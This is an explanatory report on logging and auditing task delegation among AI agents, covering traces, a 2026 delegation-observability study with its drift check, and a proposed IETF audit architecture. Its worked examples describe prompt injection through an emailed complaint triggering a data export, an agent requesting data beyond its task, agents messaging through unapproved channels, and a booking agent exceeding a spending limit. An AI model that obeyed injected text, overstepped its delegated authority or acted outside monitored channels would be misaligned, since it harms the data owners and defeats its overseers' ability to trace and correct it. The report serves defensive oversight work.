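# Monitoring task delegation between AI agents and the requests behind their actions

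## What a delegation log records and what it is meant to reveal

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search, a database or an email account, in a repeated loop until it has finished a task. In some systems, one agent divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. Monitoring task delegation means recording these handovers and the requests that prompted them, so that an investigator who finds a harmful action can trace it back to whoever asked for it. An agent's principal is the person or service on whose authority it acts. The delegation lineage is the chain of handovers that leads from an action back to the principal. A delegation log records who assigned which task to whom, when, and with what authority.

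In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for such records, Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three measures: identifiers that link an action to a particular agent, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. They also warned that an agent could start other agents, and that no methods yet existed for determining when this had happened.

### How one request becomes many actions

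Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, built on the company's Claude models. When a user types a question, a lead agent, the orchestrator, plans the research and creates sub-agents, each with one piece of the question. Every sub-agent runs its own searches, judges the results and returns its findings to the orchestrator, which either creates more sub-agents or passes the material to another agent that adds the citations. The user sees the question and the answer, but not the steps between them. Under the rules in Anthropic's prompts, a simple factual query takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison might take 2 to 4 sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, so a single sentence from the user can lead to 20 to 60 tool calls. Early versions sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple query.

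Sub-agents work from text that the orchestrator writes, which can differ from what the user wrote. Anthropic found that a usable assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the orchestrator wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This happened without any attack on the system. An investigator who had only the user's question and the list of searches could not have explained why one agent was reading about 2021, because the explanation was in the orchestrator's instruction. Running the question again would not have settled it either, since agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts, so the system has to record each assignment when the orchestrator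 makes it.

### Three kinds of record

An action log lists what an agent did, including the tools it called, the files it read, and the messages it sent. The software around the model writes this log, and each tool's provider may keep its own. Chan and colleagues point out that the company operating an agent can see all of its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider can see only the requests that reach its own service. A bank, for example, would have a record of a transfer that an agent ordered, but not of the conversation that led to it.

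A delegation log can be a separate file, or an investigator can derive much of it from a trace, which records the steps of a computation and which step triggered each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export traces. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that each user prompt is the root of a tree whose branches are the model requests and tool calls it triggered. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent's steps appear under the tool call that created it, so one trace shows the whole chain of delegation. AAIF's *Agent observability*, a guide for developers, lists OpenHands, Goose and OpenClaw as offering something similar, though support varies by product.

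Such a trace is still not a full delegation log. According to Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude Code, telemetry is off until the operator turns it on, and by default it leaves out the content an agent reads and writes. An investigator could see that agent A started agent B, but not what A asked B to do. The identity on each event comes from the credential the application uses to call Anthropic, so if one application serves many people, the developer has to add the identity of the person behind each request. If the server that collects the entries is unreachable, the agent carries on and the software drops the data, by default without warning, so a gap in the log is weak evidence that nothing happened.

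Recording who authorised an action is harder than recording the order of actions. An O'Reilly article on delegation argues that, in most current systems, logs may show that one service called another but cannot show that anyone authorised the delegation. Its author is developing a protocol to fill this gap, and so has an interest in readers accepting that it exists. Anthropic's own guide does, however, support the article on the narrower matter of identity.

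The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Customers who run agents on commercial models mostly cannot read the original. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, they receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and the full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same policy, with summaries for customers who ask for them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how operators of its gpt-oss models can return the raw text along with the answer. A company that investigates its own agents will therefore often have two logs and, at best, a summary of the reasoning.

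The logs and the reasoning also serve different purposes. Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility, which is information about who uses agents, where, how and why, from explainability, which is the ability to understand why a system generated a particular output. Action logs and delegation logs provide visibility. Only the chain of thought bears directly on explainability, and only to the extent that it matches the process that produced the action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which arguably makes their actions more legible than those of human agents, but that the agents remain black boxes.

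### One log line with three possible histories

Suppose a company's action log contains the line "agent 7 exported the customer table". Agent 7 is a sub-agent with permission to export customer data because exports are part of its normal work.

A sales manager may have asked for a list of customers, and the orchestrator gave the job to agent 7. Or agent 4, whose task was to summarise support tickets, may have asked agent 7 for the table, although nothing in its assignment covered customer data. The request may also have come from outside the company, if agent 7 was reading an emailed complaint that contained an instruction to export the table. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes security guidance, includes hijacking of agents' behaviour and abuse of identity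 and privilege among its ten main risks for agent software.

| What happened | Action log | Delegation log | Chain of thought, if available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales manager asked | Export by agent 7 | Manager to orchestrator to agent 7; the task is the export, within the manager's authority | May mention the assignment |
| Agent 4 asked without authority | Message from agent 4, then the export | Agent 4 to agent 7; agent 4's own task covers support tickets only | May mention agent 4's message |
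| The complaint contained an instruction | Complaint opened, then the export | Agent 7's task is to read the complaint; no assignment to export | May mention the sentence in the complaint |

The delegation log is the record that an investigator can use to tell the manager's request from the unauthorised one, provided that it includes the scope of each assignment. Agent 4's request also traces back to a person, whoever wanted the ticket summary, so without the scope its whole lineage looks legitimate. The investigator has to notice that agent 4 had no authority to make the request. The log may have no entry for the request at all if agent 4 sent it through a channel that the operator had not provided or approved, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

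An injected instruction also leaves an export without an assignment. The missing assignment is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the log records only delegations and a document doesn't take part in them. To find the cause, the investigator needs the action log, which shows agent 7 opening the complaint shortly before the export, and then the complaint itself. With default settings, Claude Code's traces would show a reading step and an export step, but not the text that passed through either.

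An injection is harder to detect when the injected text reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator then assigns the export to agent 7 in the ordinary way, and agent 7's entry looks just as it would if the manager had requested the export. A reviewer can find the difference only by comparing the orchestrator's assignment with the principal's original words, so the log has to contain both.

Keeping all that text can compromise users' privacy. Chan and colleagues note that if agents stand in for people in many activities, information about the agents amounts to information about their users. Some cloud providers had already promised business customers not to keep logs, and Google's version of that promise in 2024 still allowed 72 hours of storage. An investigator who learned of the export a week later would find that logs kept on those terms had already been deleted. Chan and colleagues suggest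 that logs should be more detailed for riskier activities. In Anthropic's research system, engineers trace the agents' decision patterns and interactions without monitoring the contents of individual conversations. This was enough to find out why searches failed, but it would be much less useful for finding a single sentence in a complaint.

### The confused deputy

Companies already use access controls to prevent unauthorised exports, but these would not have stopped agent 7, for a reason that predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold shared time on its computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also contained the company's billing records. Users could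 name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it. The compiler could not specify which authority to use for each file. If it had opened the debugging file with the user's authority, the request would have correctly failed. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy also found problems with the obvious fixes. Refusing every file in the compiler's own directory could have blocked users with legitimate access to files there, and a special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive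 files exposed.

A permission check on a single action takes an agent, an operation and an object, and returns yes or no, for example on whether agent 7 may export a table. It doesn't take the principal as an input, so it returns yes in all three histories of the customer table, which is correct given its inputs. The O'Reilly article describes how this happens in companies. When three agents share one service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, their actions look the same in the logs. An assistant with access to customer records can also ask a second agent to summarize them, and the second agent then works on records that no policy gave it permission to use.

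Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user could have given the compiler a capability for the output file but not for the billing file. Similarly, agent 7 would have no standing access to customer data and would receive a capability with each authorised export. Neither agent 4 nor the text of the complaint could supply one. However, if agent 7 already held the capability for a legitimate task when it read the complaint, the injected sentence could still induce it to misuse that access. Current practice falls short of even this protection. According to the O'Reilly article, when agents are chained under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each further agent either reuses the original access token, which gives it more access than it needs, or has no token, in which case its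 step goes untracked.

Hardy's compiler never mistook a file name for a command, but a language model can make that kind of mistake. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's reasoning that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. The agency advises designers to rely on conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do. A delegation log alone is not such a safeguard, since it only provides evidence afterwards. It could become part of one if a gateway (software between agents and their tools) compared each call with the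 recorded assignment before allowing it.

### Two questions for each case

In any case where agents passed work to one another, we can ask what the upstream record showed and what it left unexplained. If agent 4 had asked for the customer table through an approved channel, a full delegation log would show who asked, when, and that the request went beyond agent 4's task. It would not show why agent 4 wanted the table or why agent 7 accepted another agent's word as sufficient.

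## Linking each action to its delegation: a formal study from 2026

An investigator who has action logs and traces but no delegation log can try to infer the delegations by grouping actions that share a user, a time or a trace. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that this cannot work in general because, under the conditions they set out, the same log is compatible with several accounts of which action belonged to which delegation. Software therefore has to record the delegation when the agent acts.

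Both authors work at Splunk, which sells software for collecting and analysing logs. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that more than 15,000 organisations used Splunk's platform when Cisco completed its $28 billion purchase of the firm. Splunk also sells a product for observing AI agents, so it stands to gain if companies decide that their present logs are inadequate. Readers can check the mathematical argument themselves, but the experiments warrant more caution because the authors designed and scored them.

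Other papers from 2026 describe the same gap. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), the log records agent B's call to an outside service but not that agent A assigned the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for properly authenticated calls that nobody can link to a task a human authorised. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper does not establish whether the survey's sample was representative.

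### Two histories that fit the same six events

Mishra and Sharad define a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a principal gives to an agent, whose scope does not depend on any single run or trace. In their example, one agent works under two delegations, d₁ and d₂, during overlapping periods. The log contains six actions in Drive (file storage), Slack (chat) and Confluence (shared documentation). The actions fall into two traces, A and B.

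The paper then proposes two ways of assigning the actions. One gives d₁ everything in trace A, and the other gives d₁ everything done in Drive. As printed, the example doesn't work, because trace A contains all the Drive actions and nothing else, so both rules give d₁ the same three events. A different second grouping repairs it:

| Event | Trace | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁: read a Drive file | A | d₁ | d₁ |
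| e₂: read a Slack channel | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₃: read another Drive file | A | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₄: read a Confluence page | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₅: post to Slack | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₆: write a Drive file | A | d₁ | d₂ |

After reading the two Drive files, the task wrote another Drive file in history 1 and posted to Slack in history 2. This difference would matter a great deal to an investigator if the files were confidential, but every log entry would have the same time, agent, tool, file and trace in both histories. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each delegation gets at least one.

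The general proof uses the same idea. Let E be the set of recorded events, together with their causal links and attributes, such as actor, action, resource and time. A hidden relation assigns each event to a delegation. Let S and S′ be two different subsets of E, each containing some but not all of the events. In one possible world, the events in S ran under delegation d₁ and the rest under d₂. In another, the events in S′ ran under d₁ and the rest under d₂. Both worlds produce the same log because nothing in the log depends on the assignment. The assignment is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that no analysis of these data can recover it with certainty.

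The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on one assumption, that the attributes of an event do not encode which delegation it belonged to. Given that assumption, the result is nearly obvious, since nobody can recover a fact from a log that omits it and contains nothing that depends on it. The result only rules out certainty, so an investigator may still be able to make good guesses. For example, one who knows that the agent usually finishes one job before starting the next could rule out most of the 62 divisions as unlikely. How inaccurate such guesses are and whether real logs satisfy the assumption are empirical questions.

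### Logs that already record part of the delegation

Some widely used logs only partly meet this requirement. The format in Google Cloud's *AuditLog* has a field for the original user whose action set off a chain of service calls, followed by a list of the services and jobs involved. A separate field lists, in order, the identities that acted through a service account. The format also has a place for information about callers that are agents, but the type defined for it has no fields yet.

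AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can similarly record in its logs the user on whose behalf a service made a request. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), developers can also exchange a user's access token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent.

The remaining ambiguity depends on what these fields contain. If Alice issued d₁ and Bob issued d₂, a field naming the original user would match each of the six events to its delegation. If Alice issued both, the field would name her every time, and all 62 divisions would remain possible. A job identifier could separate her two tasks if each ran as its own job and every service recorded the identifier, but Google Cloud lets each service's team decide what that field contains. The proposition therefore holds for only some groups of events in a real log.

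Actions can be harder to trace to a request when agents have their own accounts. AWS says that when one of its agents calls other AWS services, the audit log records the calls under the agent's own role, while the agent's tool calls and conversations go into a separate internal journal. An investigator would have to match the two records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for traces, provides identifiers for agents and conversations, but none of the attributes it requires or recommends identifies a delegation. These identifiers also have to be preserved when a task passes to another company's systems, and a proposed internet standard addresses this.

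### Why a trace is not a delegation

A trace links events by cause, while a delegation concerns the authority under which a step took place, so traces and delegations may not match one to one. If an agent searches three databases in parallel and a queue repeats one failed search an hour later, the result may be four unconnected traces under one delegation. An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent with narrower authority, so that a single trace runs through two delegations. Mishra and Sharad therefore model an agent's work as two graphs: an execution graph, which links events by cause, and an authority graph, which links each delegation to those created under it.

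They also define a measure of the mismatch, Comp(d), which is the number of causally separate groups that contain events from a delegation d. If Comp(d) is greater than 1, any method that treats a trace as a task will split the delegation. The opposite mismatch occurs when one causally connected group contains events from several delegations.

The mismatch may be small within a single product. Claude Code, for example, keeps a prompt and everything it led to in the same trace. Problems arise when a sub-agent runs on software that does not pass along the trace identifier, or when a task continues after the trace it started in has ended.

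In the paper's five-event example, the number of tasks an analyst finds depends on how the analyst groups the events. A single agent, acting for one user, reads a document, searches a sales channel in Slack, reads a second document, posts a draft summary and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. Grouping the events by time gives one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five.

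Mishra and Sharad argue that stamping every event with a session or task identifier does not reliably link actions to delegations, because a task involving several agents produces separate sessions on different systems, and retries can create further sessions for the same delegation. A flat identifier also cannot show that one agent's assignment came from another's. If sessions 12 and 15 belong to an orchestrator and its sub-agent, the numbers don't show that one delegated to the other.

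OpenTelemetry can already carry a "delegation_id" as free text from one service to the next, but the software would still need rules on who may create an identifier, how it relates to sub-agents' identifiers, and whether "read" means the same thing in two different tools. It would also need a way to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose identifier got lost.

### Four requirements for a delegation record

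Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements from these failures. They call a system that meets them "delegation-observable", meaning that an investigator can retrieve all the events that ran under each delegation, including those of sub-agents, without guessing from time windows which events belong to it. Mishra and Sharad assigned the ratings in the table themselves.

| Requirement | What the record must provide | Ordinary audit logs | Traces |
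|---|---|---|---|
| R1: persistent context | Each event carries the identifier of a lasting delegation | No | Partly |
| R2: separate structures | Authority has its own representation, independent of causal links | No | No |
| R3: lineage closure | A search for a delegation also returns everything delegated under it | No | No |
| R4: common vocabulary | Actions and resources have comparable names across tools | Partly | Partly |

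Google Cloud's audit log format preserves an ordered chain of identities, so the "No" for audit logs under R3 seems too harsh. The chain shows who acted through whom, but it does not represent each assignment as a separate object that an investigator can search for.

Lineage closure uses pointers from each delegation to its parent. Suppose a user gives the orchestrator delegation d₀, the orchestrator creates d₁ for a sub-agent, and that sub-agent creates d₂ for another sub-agent. The record for d₂ lists d₁ as its parent, and the record for d₁ lists d₀. A search for d₀ follows these pointers and returns the events under all three delegations, even if each agent ran on a different system with its own trace.

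In the earlier example of the customer table, agent 4 was summarising support tickets when it asked agent 7 for an export. If agent 7's delegation had agent 4's as its parent, a search for the ticket task would return many ticket reads and one export of customer data. The export would look out of place, but the log would not establish that it was unauthorised. The proposed format has fields for the principal, agent, tool, action and resource, and an optional one for the parent delegation, but only its free-form labels could hold the wording or limits of an assignment. Mishra and Sharad chose to leave out prompts and file contents. This protects privacy, but an investigator would have to find the scope of agent 4's task somewhere else.

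### How the gateway issues and binds identifiers

The study proposes a common event format, the Common Information Model (CIM), and a gateway that fills in its fields. The gateway doesn't block anything, and may be either a separate program that all of an agent's network traffic passes through or a software library inside the agent's own system.

When a principal delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier and ties it to the principal's authenticated identity and the time of issue. It then intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and either attaches the identifier or checks the one already attached. If the call comes from a sub-agent with its own delegation, the gateway also adds a link to the parent. Next it uses fixed rules to translate the tool's name for the operation into a shared vocabulary, so the same operation always gets the same name. The core verbs are read, write, share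 and invoke. For example, "download" and "readFile" both become "read", and "addMember" becomes "share". Finally, the gateway writes the event to the log. If a call arrives without any delegation, the gateway marks the event as unbound so an investigator can see that the link is missing.

The gateway uses its own observations to identify the principal, the time, the tool and the delegation, and treats anything the agent supplies as an unverified hint. If the two conflict, the gateway keeps its own value and can record the discrepancy. Without this rule, a faulty or compromised component could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

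Linking each call to the right task identifier is harder than the description of this design suggests. Like the investigator with the six events, a gateway that receives a call from an agent with two open tasks cannot tell from the call alone which task it serves. Something has to carry the identifier from the time it is issued until the call is made. If every task runs in its own session, the gateway can tie the identifier to the session. If one process works on several tasks at once, the gateway depends on the agent's software to attach the right identifier, and a mix-up between two tasks from the same person would produce an unambiguous but wrong log entry. The study's experiments do not measure how often this happens.

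Cryptographic signatures address a related problem by making later tampering with delegation records easier to detect, but they can't correct an entry that was already wrong when the parties signed it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype that checks co-signed records of which delegation came from which, and reports that it worked on AWS and in live workflows with language models. The paper claims that the prototype supports audits after an incident but doesn't claim that it prevents prompt injection.

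### The drift check

Once every event is linked to a delegation, software can track how a task develops. Mishra and Sharad call it execution drift when a task's range of activity widens without anyone extending its authority. Their check collects every combination of tool class, action, resource class and sensitivity label that occurs under a delegation and its descendants, a set they call the delegation's envelope. Drift occurs when the envelope grows in a way the operator monitors, such as a new class of data, a first write or share, or a higher sensitivity label, and the lineage contains no new approval covering the change.

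In the study's example, a user asks an agent to "summarize our Q4 sales performance." The agent reads a sales spreadsheet, as expected, and then searches the customer database for market segments, which is plausible. Next, it reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a Slack channel with a broad membership. If the agent has access to all four systems, each system's log contains one permitted action and nothing suspicious. A shared delegation identifier links the four entries into a sequence, where a reviewer can see that the agent moved to a new, more sensitive class of data in the third step and began sharing in the fourth, with no approval between them.

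The paper sketches a simple detector that builds a baseline from the early events of a task and raises an alert if a later event adds a high-impact combination without any subsequent approval. Its alerts depend heavily on how the operator sets it up. If the baseline period is long enough to include the pay table, reading people's salaries counts as normal for the task. The paper's examples of high-impact events are sharing with someone outside the company and writing to a sensitive class of resource. These don't cover reading the pay table or posting to a channel inside the company, so the operator would have to add rules for both.

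Stricter rules would flag more ordinary work. An appendix to the same paper describes a nearly identical task, in which a user asks for a summary of Q4 sales and a memo. The agent reads the spreadsheet, queries the customer database, writes the memo and shares it in a restricted finance channel. Nothing is wrong, but the first write and the first share both widen the envelope without a new approval. Because the check doesn't use the content of the request, an operator who monitors all first writes and shares would receive an alert about a memo the user had asked for.

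Mishra and Sharad present drift as a signal for human review and say that it does not detect prompt injection or identify a cause. They did not test how many cases of drift the check finds or how many false alarms it raises. Their experiments measured only the effort of writing the query, which they count as 2 operations with their format and 7 to 11 without it.

### What the experiments measured

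Most of the evidence comes from simulated activity. The authors generated events for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 200,000 to 2 million delegations a day, each containing 20 to 500 events. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations, and 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. The authors chose these ranges as a stress test and do not claim that they are typical of real companies. They also built a small live system with LangGraph, a framework for running agents, in which agents made real tool calls through a gateway. They used the roughly 70,000 events it produced to estimate the overhead of the extra logging.

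They ran three workflows. In the parallel workflow, an agent read from several tools at once and then combined the results. The sub-agent workflow had agents passing work to other agents, and the retry workflow was full of failed attempts and changes of course. The authors then tried to recover the delegations with three methods that had no access to delegation identifiers:

- **Trace only** groups events by trace identifier. Where there is none, it falls back on the session or task identifier, or leaves the event on its own.
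- **Time window** groups events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of one another, using whichever window works best for the workflow.
- **Hybrid** starts from traces and sessions and merges them by time, user, agent and tool. The authors regard it as an approximation of current practice in security teams.

Recall is the share of a delegation's true events that a method finds. The table gives the median recall across delegations, with the 5th percentile in brackets. It also gives the median ambiguity, which is meant to count the different groupings that fit the log, so the ideal value is 1.

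| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Sub-agent | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Retry | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

The clearest result is that traces failed in the parallel and retry workflows. A typical delegation was spread over 35 causally separate groups in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow, so treating each trace as a whole task found only about one event in twenty. Trace grouping still had an ambiguity of 1 in both workflows, because it produced a single result even though that result was badly incomplete.

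The hybrid method's perfect recall does not show that it groups events correctly, because a method that put every event in the log into one group would also have a recall of 1. If a delegation contained 20 events and the hybrid method returned those 20 along with 180 from other people's tasks, its recall would be perfect, but 90% of the events it returned would not belong to the delegation. An investigator relying on that result would blame people for actions that had nothing to do with them. Mishra and Sharad note that their baselines merge overlapping delegations, but they do not report precision, the share of returned events that belong to the delegation, so the size of this error is unknown.

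The ambiguity figures are also hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, the number of groupings that fit the log depends only on the log, which was the same for all three methods, yet the figures differ by factors of up to 100,000. They must therefore depend partly on how each method generates its candidates. The paper's discussion also conflicts with its results table. In the discussion, the figure of 10,856 belongs to trace grouping and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid method, but the table lists both under the time window. The table is more plausible, at least for the 10,856, because each delegation in the sub-agent workflow produced one connected trace, which should have made grouping by trace easy.

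That detail weakens the part of the study most relevant to delegation between agents. The authors included the sub-agent workflow to test what happens when work is scattered across systems, but their simulation didn't scatter it. They acknowledge that the match between traces and delegations was a coincidence of the set-up. They argue that traces break up when agents delegate to one another, but these results neither confirm nor refute that claim.

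The proposed system scores 1 on both ambiguity and recall by construction, because the gateway writes the correct delegation into each event and the authors took their ground truth from the same gateway. They say their purpose was to measure how badly the other methods do. The perfect scores apply only to events that the gateway covers. In the simulation, each call had an 80% chance of passing through the gateway, and the paper does not report recall across all calls.

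The experiments compare a complete delegation record with no delegation record. None of the three tested methods is a session identifier used alone or a delegation identifier carried as free text, the simpler remedies that the authors discuss as natural alternatives but reject. Including these would have made the comparison more informative, because the experiments do not show how much the lineage rules and the gateway checks add to a plain identifier.

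The extra logging added little overhead in the live system. The average event grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the added delay stayed below 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. The authors expect more overhead in full-scale use. At a billion events a day, the top of their simulated range, the additional 247 bytes per event would total about 247 gigabytes daily. Searches ran at about the same speed but were simpler to write, with 1 to 3 operations instead of 5 to 14. The authors counted these operations themselves and did not run a timed test with analysts.

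### Calls outside the gateway and questions of intent

An action that does not pass through the gateway leaves no direct signal in this system. Mishra and Sharad argue that it may leave an indirect one if the company keeps a list of the tools its agents use, because an investigator can then notice that a listed tool produced no events during a task. But the agent may not have needed that tool, so the absence of events is informative only if there was reason to expect some. Where the company forces all traffic through the gateway, any connection that goes around it breaks a rule and can set off a separate alarm, though that protection comes from the network rather than the log. Mishra and Sharad's threat model covers insiders who misuse legitimate access and excludes attackers who have taken control of the gateway.

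The system attributes the actions it covers to delegations but does not infer intent. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in a document, the gateway records the resulting action under the delegation active at the time. In the case of the emailed complaint, agent 7's export of the customer table would appear under the task of reading the complaint, with the employee who assigned that task as the principal. The entry would be accurate because the export ran under that employee's authority, but an investigator who concluded that the employee wanted the export would accuse the wrong person. Even the agent's written reasoning, where available, may not establish the motive.

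## Tracing requests between organisations: the proposed internet audit standard

Mishra and Sharad's gateway can label only the calls that pass through it. When an agent at one company hands a task to an agent at another, the second company uses its own software and logs, which may not preserve the first company's delegation identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common way to record such handovers. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose working groups write many of the internet's technical standards. Kühlewind works for the telecoms company Ericsson and Birkholz for Fraunhofer SIT, a German institute for IT security.

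### A draft without a working group

The proposal is far from being a standard. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made to the IETF in May 2026, for a session to discuss forming a working group. The group would have defined common formats for audit records and a way to pass audit information between companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's history contains no explanation. No AUDIT working group had formed by early October 2026.

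The IETF was willing to discuss agents. Three of the five such sessions at its July meeting concerned communication and coordination between AI agents (IETF, 2026). A refusal also isn't necessarily final. According to the IETF's *BOF Requests*, a January 2026 version of a proposal for secure collaboration between agents failed, but a new version had been approved by June.

Kühlewind and Birkholz have continued without a group. They published the first version of their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, in May and revised it on 7 September. The revision adds that the records are for working out what happened after the fact, and that using them to block actions in real time is out of scope. The draft remains an individual one that the IETF has not endorsed, and it will expire on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. Even if the IETF published it, it would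 be informational. The binding rules would come from further specifications, which Kühlewind and Birkholz list as possible future work.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) define a format for the content of an agent's session in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a related draft with the same standing. They published it in February, revised it on 31 August, and do intend it to become a standard.

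### Who creates the records and how they are linked

In the proposed architecture, each participant records its own part of the work, so an auditor doesn't depend on a single observer. Kühlewind and Birkholz define four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe an operation at the point where it took effect, such as a call to a calendar service.
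- **Delegation records** name who gave authority to whom, with its scope and any constraints.
- **Authorisation transition records** describe changes in permission, such as a user's approval or the expiry of a grant.

A request would produce these records in the following order:

1. The user's software records the request and any approval.
2. The agent records its actions and each assignment to a sub-agent, which receives narrower authority than the agent has.
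3. The service that carries out the operation checks the agent's permission and records the request as it arrived, whatever the agent claims to have sent.
4. An auditing service, independent of the participants, converts the records to a common format, signs them and registers them in a log that nobody can rewrite.
5. An auditor later compares the actions with the user's request and with the permissions in force at the time.

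The records come from different companies, so each request has to carry an audit context that links them. This context includes an identifier for the whole workflow, the identifier of the preceding event, the current agent, the person or service it acts for, and the earlier participants. It could travel in HTTP headers, the lines of metadata that accompany a web request, or inside the access token that an agent presents to a service. Because no central component matches the records, an auditor may be unable to connect later actions to the original request if one company fails to pass the context on.

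Two sample records in the draft show how an auditor could find a sign that an agent acted without permission. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar. In the other, which has the same workflow identifier, the user approves a change from read access to read and write access at 10:02. An auditor who compared the times would suspect that the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved write access. An ordinary log that listed only the calendar event would contain no sign of this problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably wrote the samples separately to illustrate the fields, so the discrepancy may be accidental.

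### A flight booked through three companies

In one of the draft's use cases, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the request passes through agents at two other companies. A variation with a payment company shows what each company would know. Suppose Dana asks her assistant for a flight to Lisbon for no more than €200. The assistant passes the task to a travel agency's booking agent, which asks a payment company's agent to charge her card. The charge comes to €900.

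| Company | Main fields it logs | What it can see on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Dana's words and approval; delegation to the booking agent, with scope (one flight), limit (€200) and expiry | Dana's request, its own instruction and the agency's reply |
| Travel agency | The assistant's instruction; the reservation, fare and class; delegation to the payment agent, with scope (one charge), limit and expiry | The instruction it received, the reservation and the result of the payment, but not Dana's original words |
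| Payment company | The requesting agent; the person it acts for; amount; permission presented; result | The charge request and the names of earlier participants, but not the class of ticket or Dana's limit |

All three would also log the time, the shared workflow identifier and the identifier of the preceding event.

An auditor with access to all three sets of records would look for the point where €200 became €900. If the assistant's delegation record contains no limit, the assistant dropped it. If the limit is there but the agency authorised a charge of €900, the booking agent exceeded its instructions. If the agency authorised only €200, the payment agent is at fault. Dana would then know which company to ask for a refund, although she might never learn why its agent made the mistake. The delegation records would be the same whether a booking agent misread the limit or favoured a fare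 that paid the agency a higher commission.

The comparison is easy because Dana named a figure. If she had asked only for a "cheap" flight, the auditor could find the agent that first left out the word, but would still have to judge whether €900 was cheap. The companies would also need a shared way to express spending limits. The only constraint in the draft's sample delegation record is an expiry time.

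### What access tokens already carry

Access tokens can already carry some of this history. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user at another service without knowing the user's password. An extension called token exchange, RFC 8693, lets an agent trade one token for another that suits the next service. The new token can include an actor claim, written `act`, which identifies who is acting for the user. The token that the booking agent presents to the payment company might contain:

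```
"sub": "dana",
"act": { "sub": "booking-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }
```

Dana is the subject, the booking agent is the current actor, and the assistant, nested inside, is an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, the payment company may consider only the current actor when it decides whether to allow the charge. The nested names are for information only.

The actor claim is a poor record of delegation. It lists the participants but not what each asked the next to do, so the payment company could not find Dana's limit in it. It also records only a single path, so if the assistant had asked a hotel agent for a room at the same time, this token would not include that request.

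Steps that don't use token exchange are missing too. When the AUDIT proposal reached the IETF's mailing lists, the engineer Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys instead. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing token mechanisms were built for one organisation's systems and a few handovers, and do not adequately express or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly.

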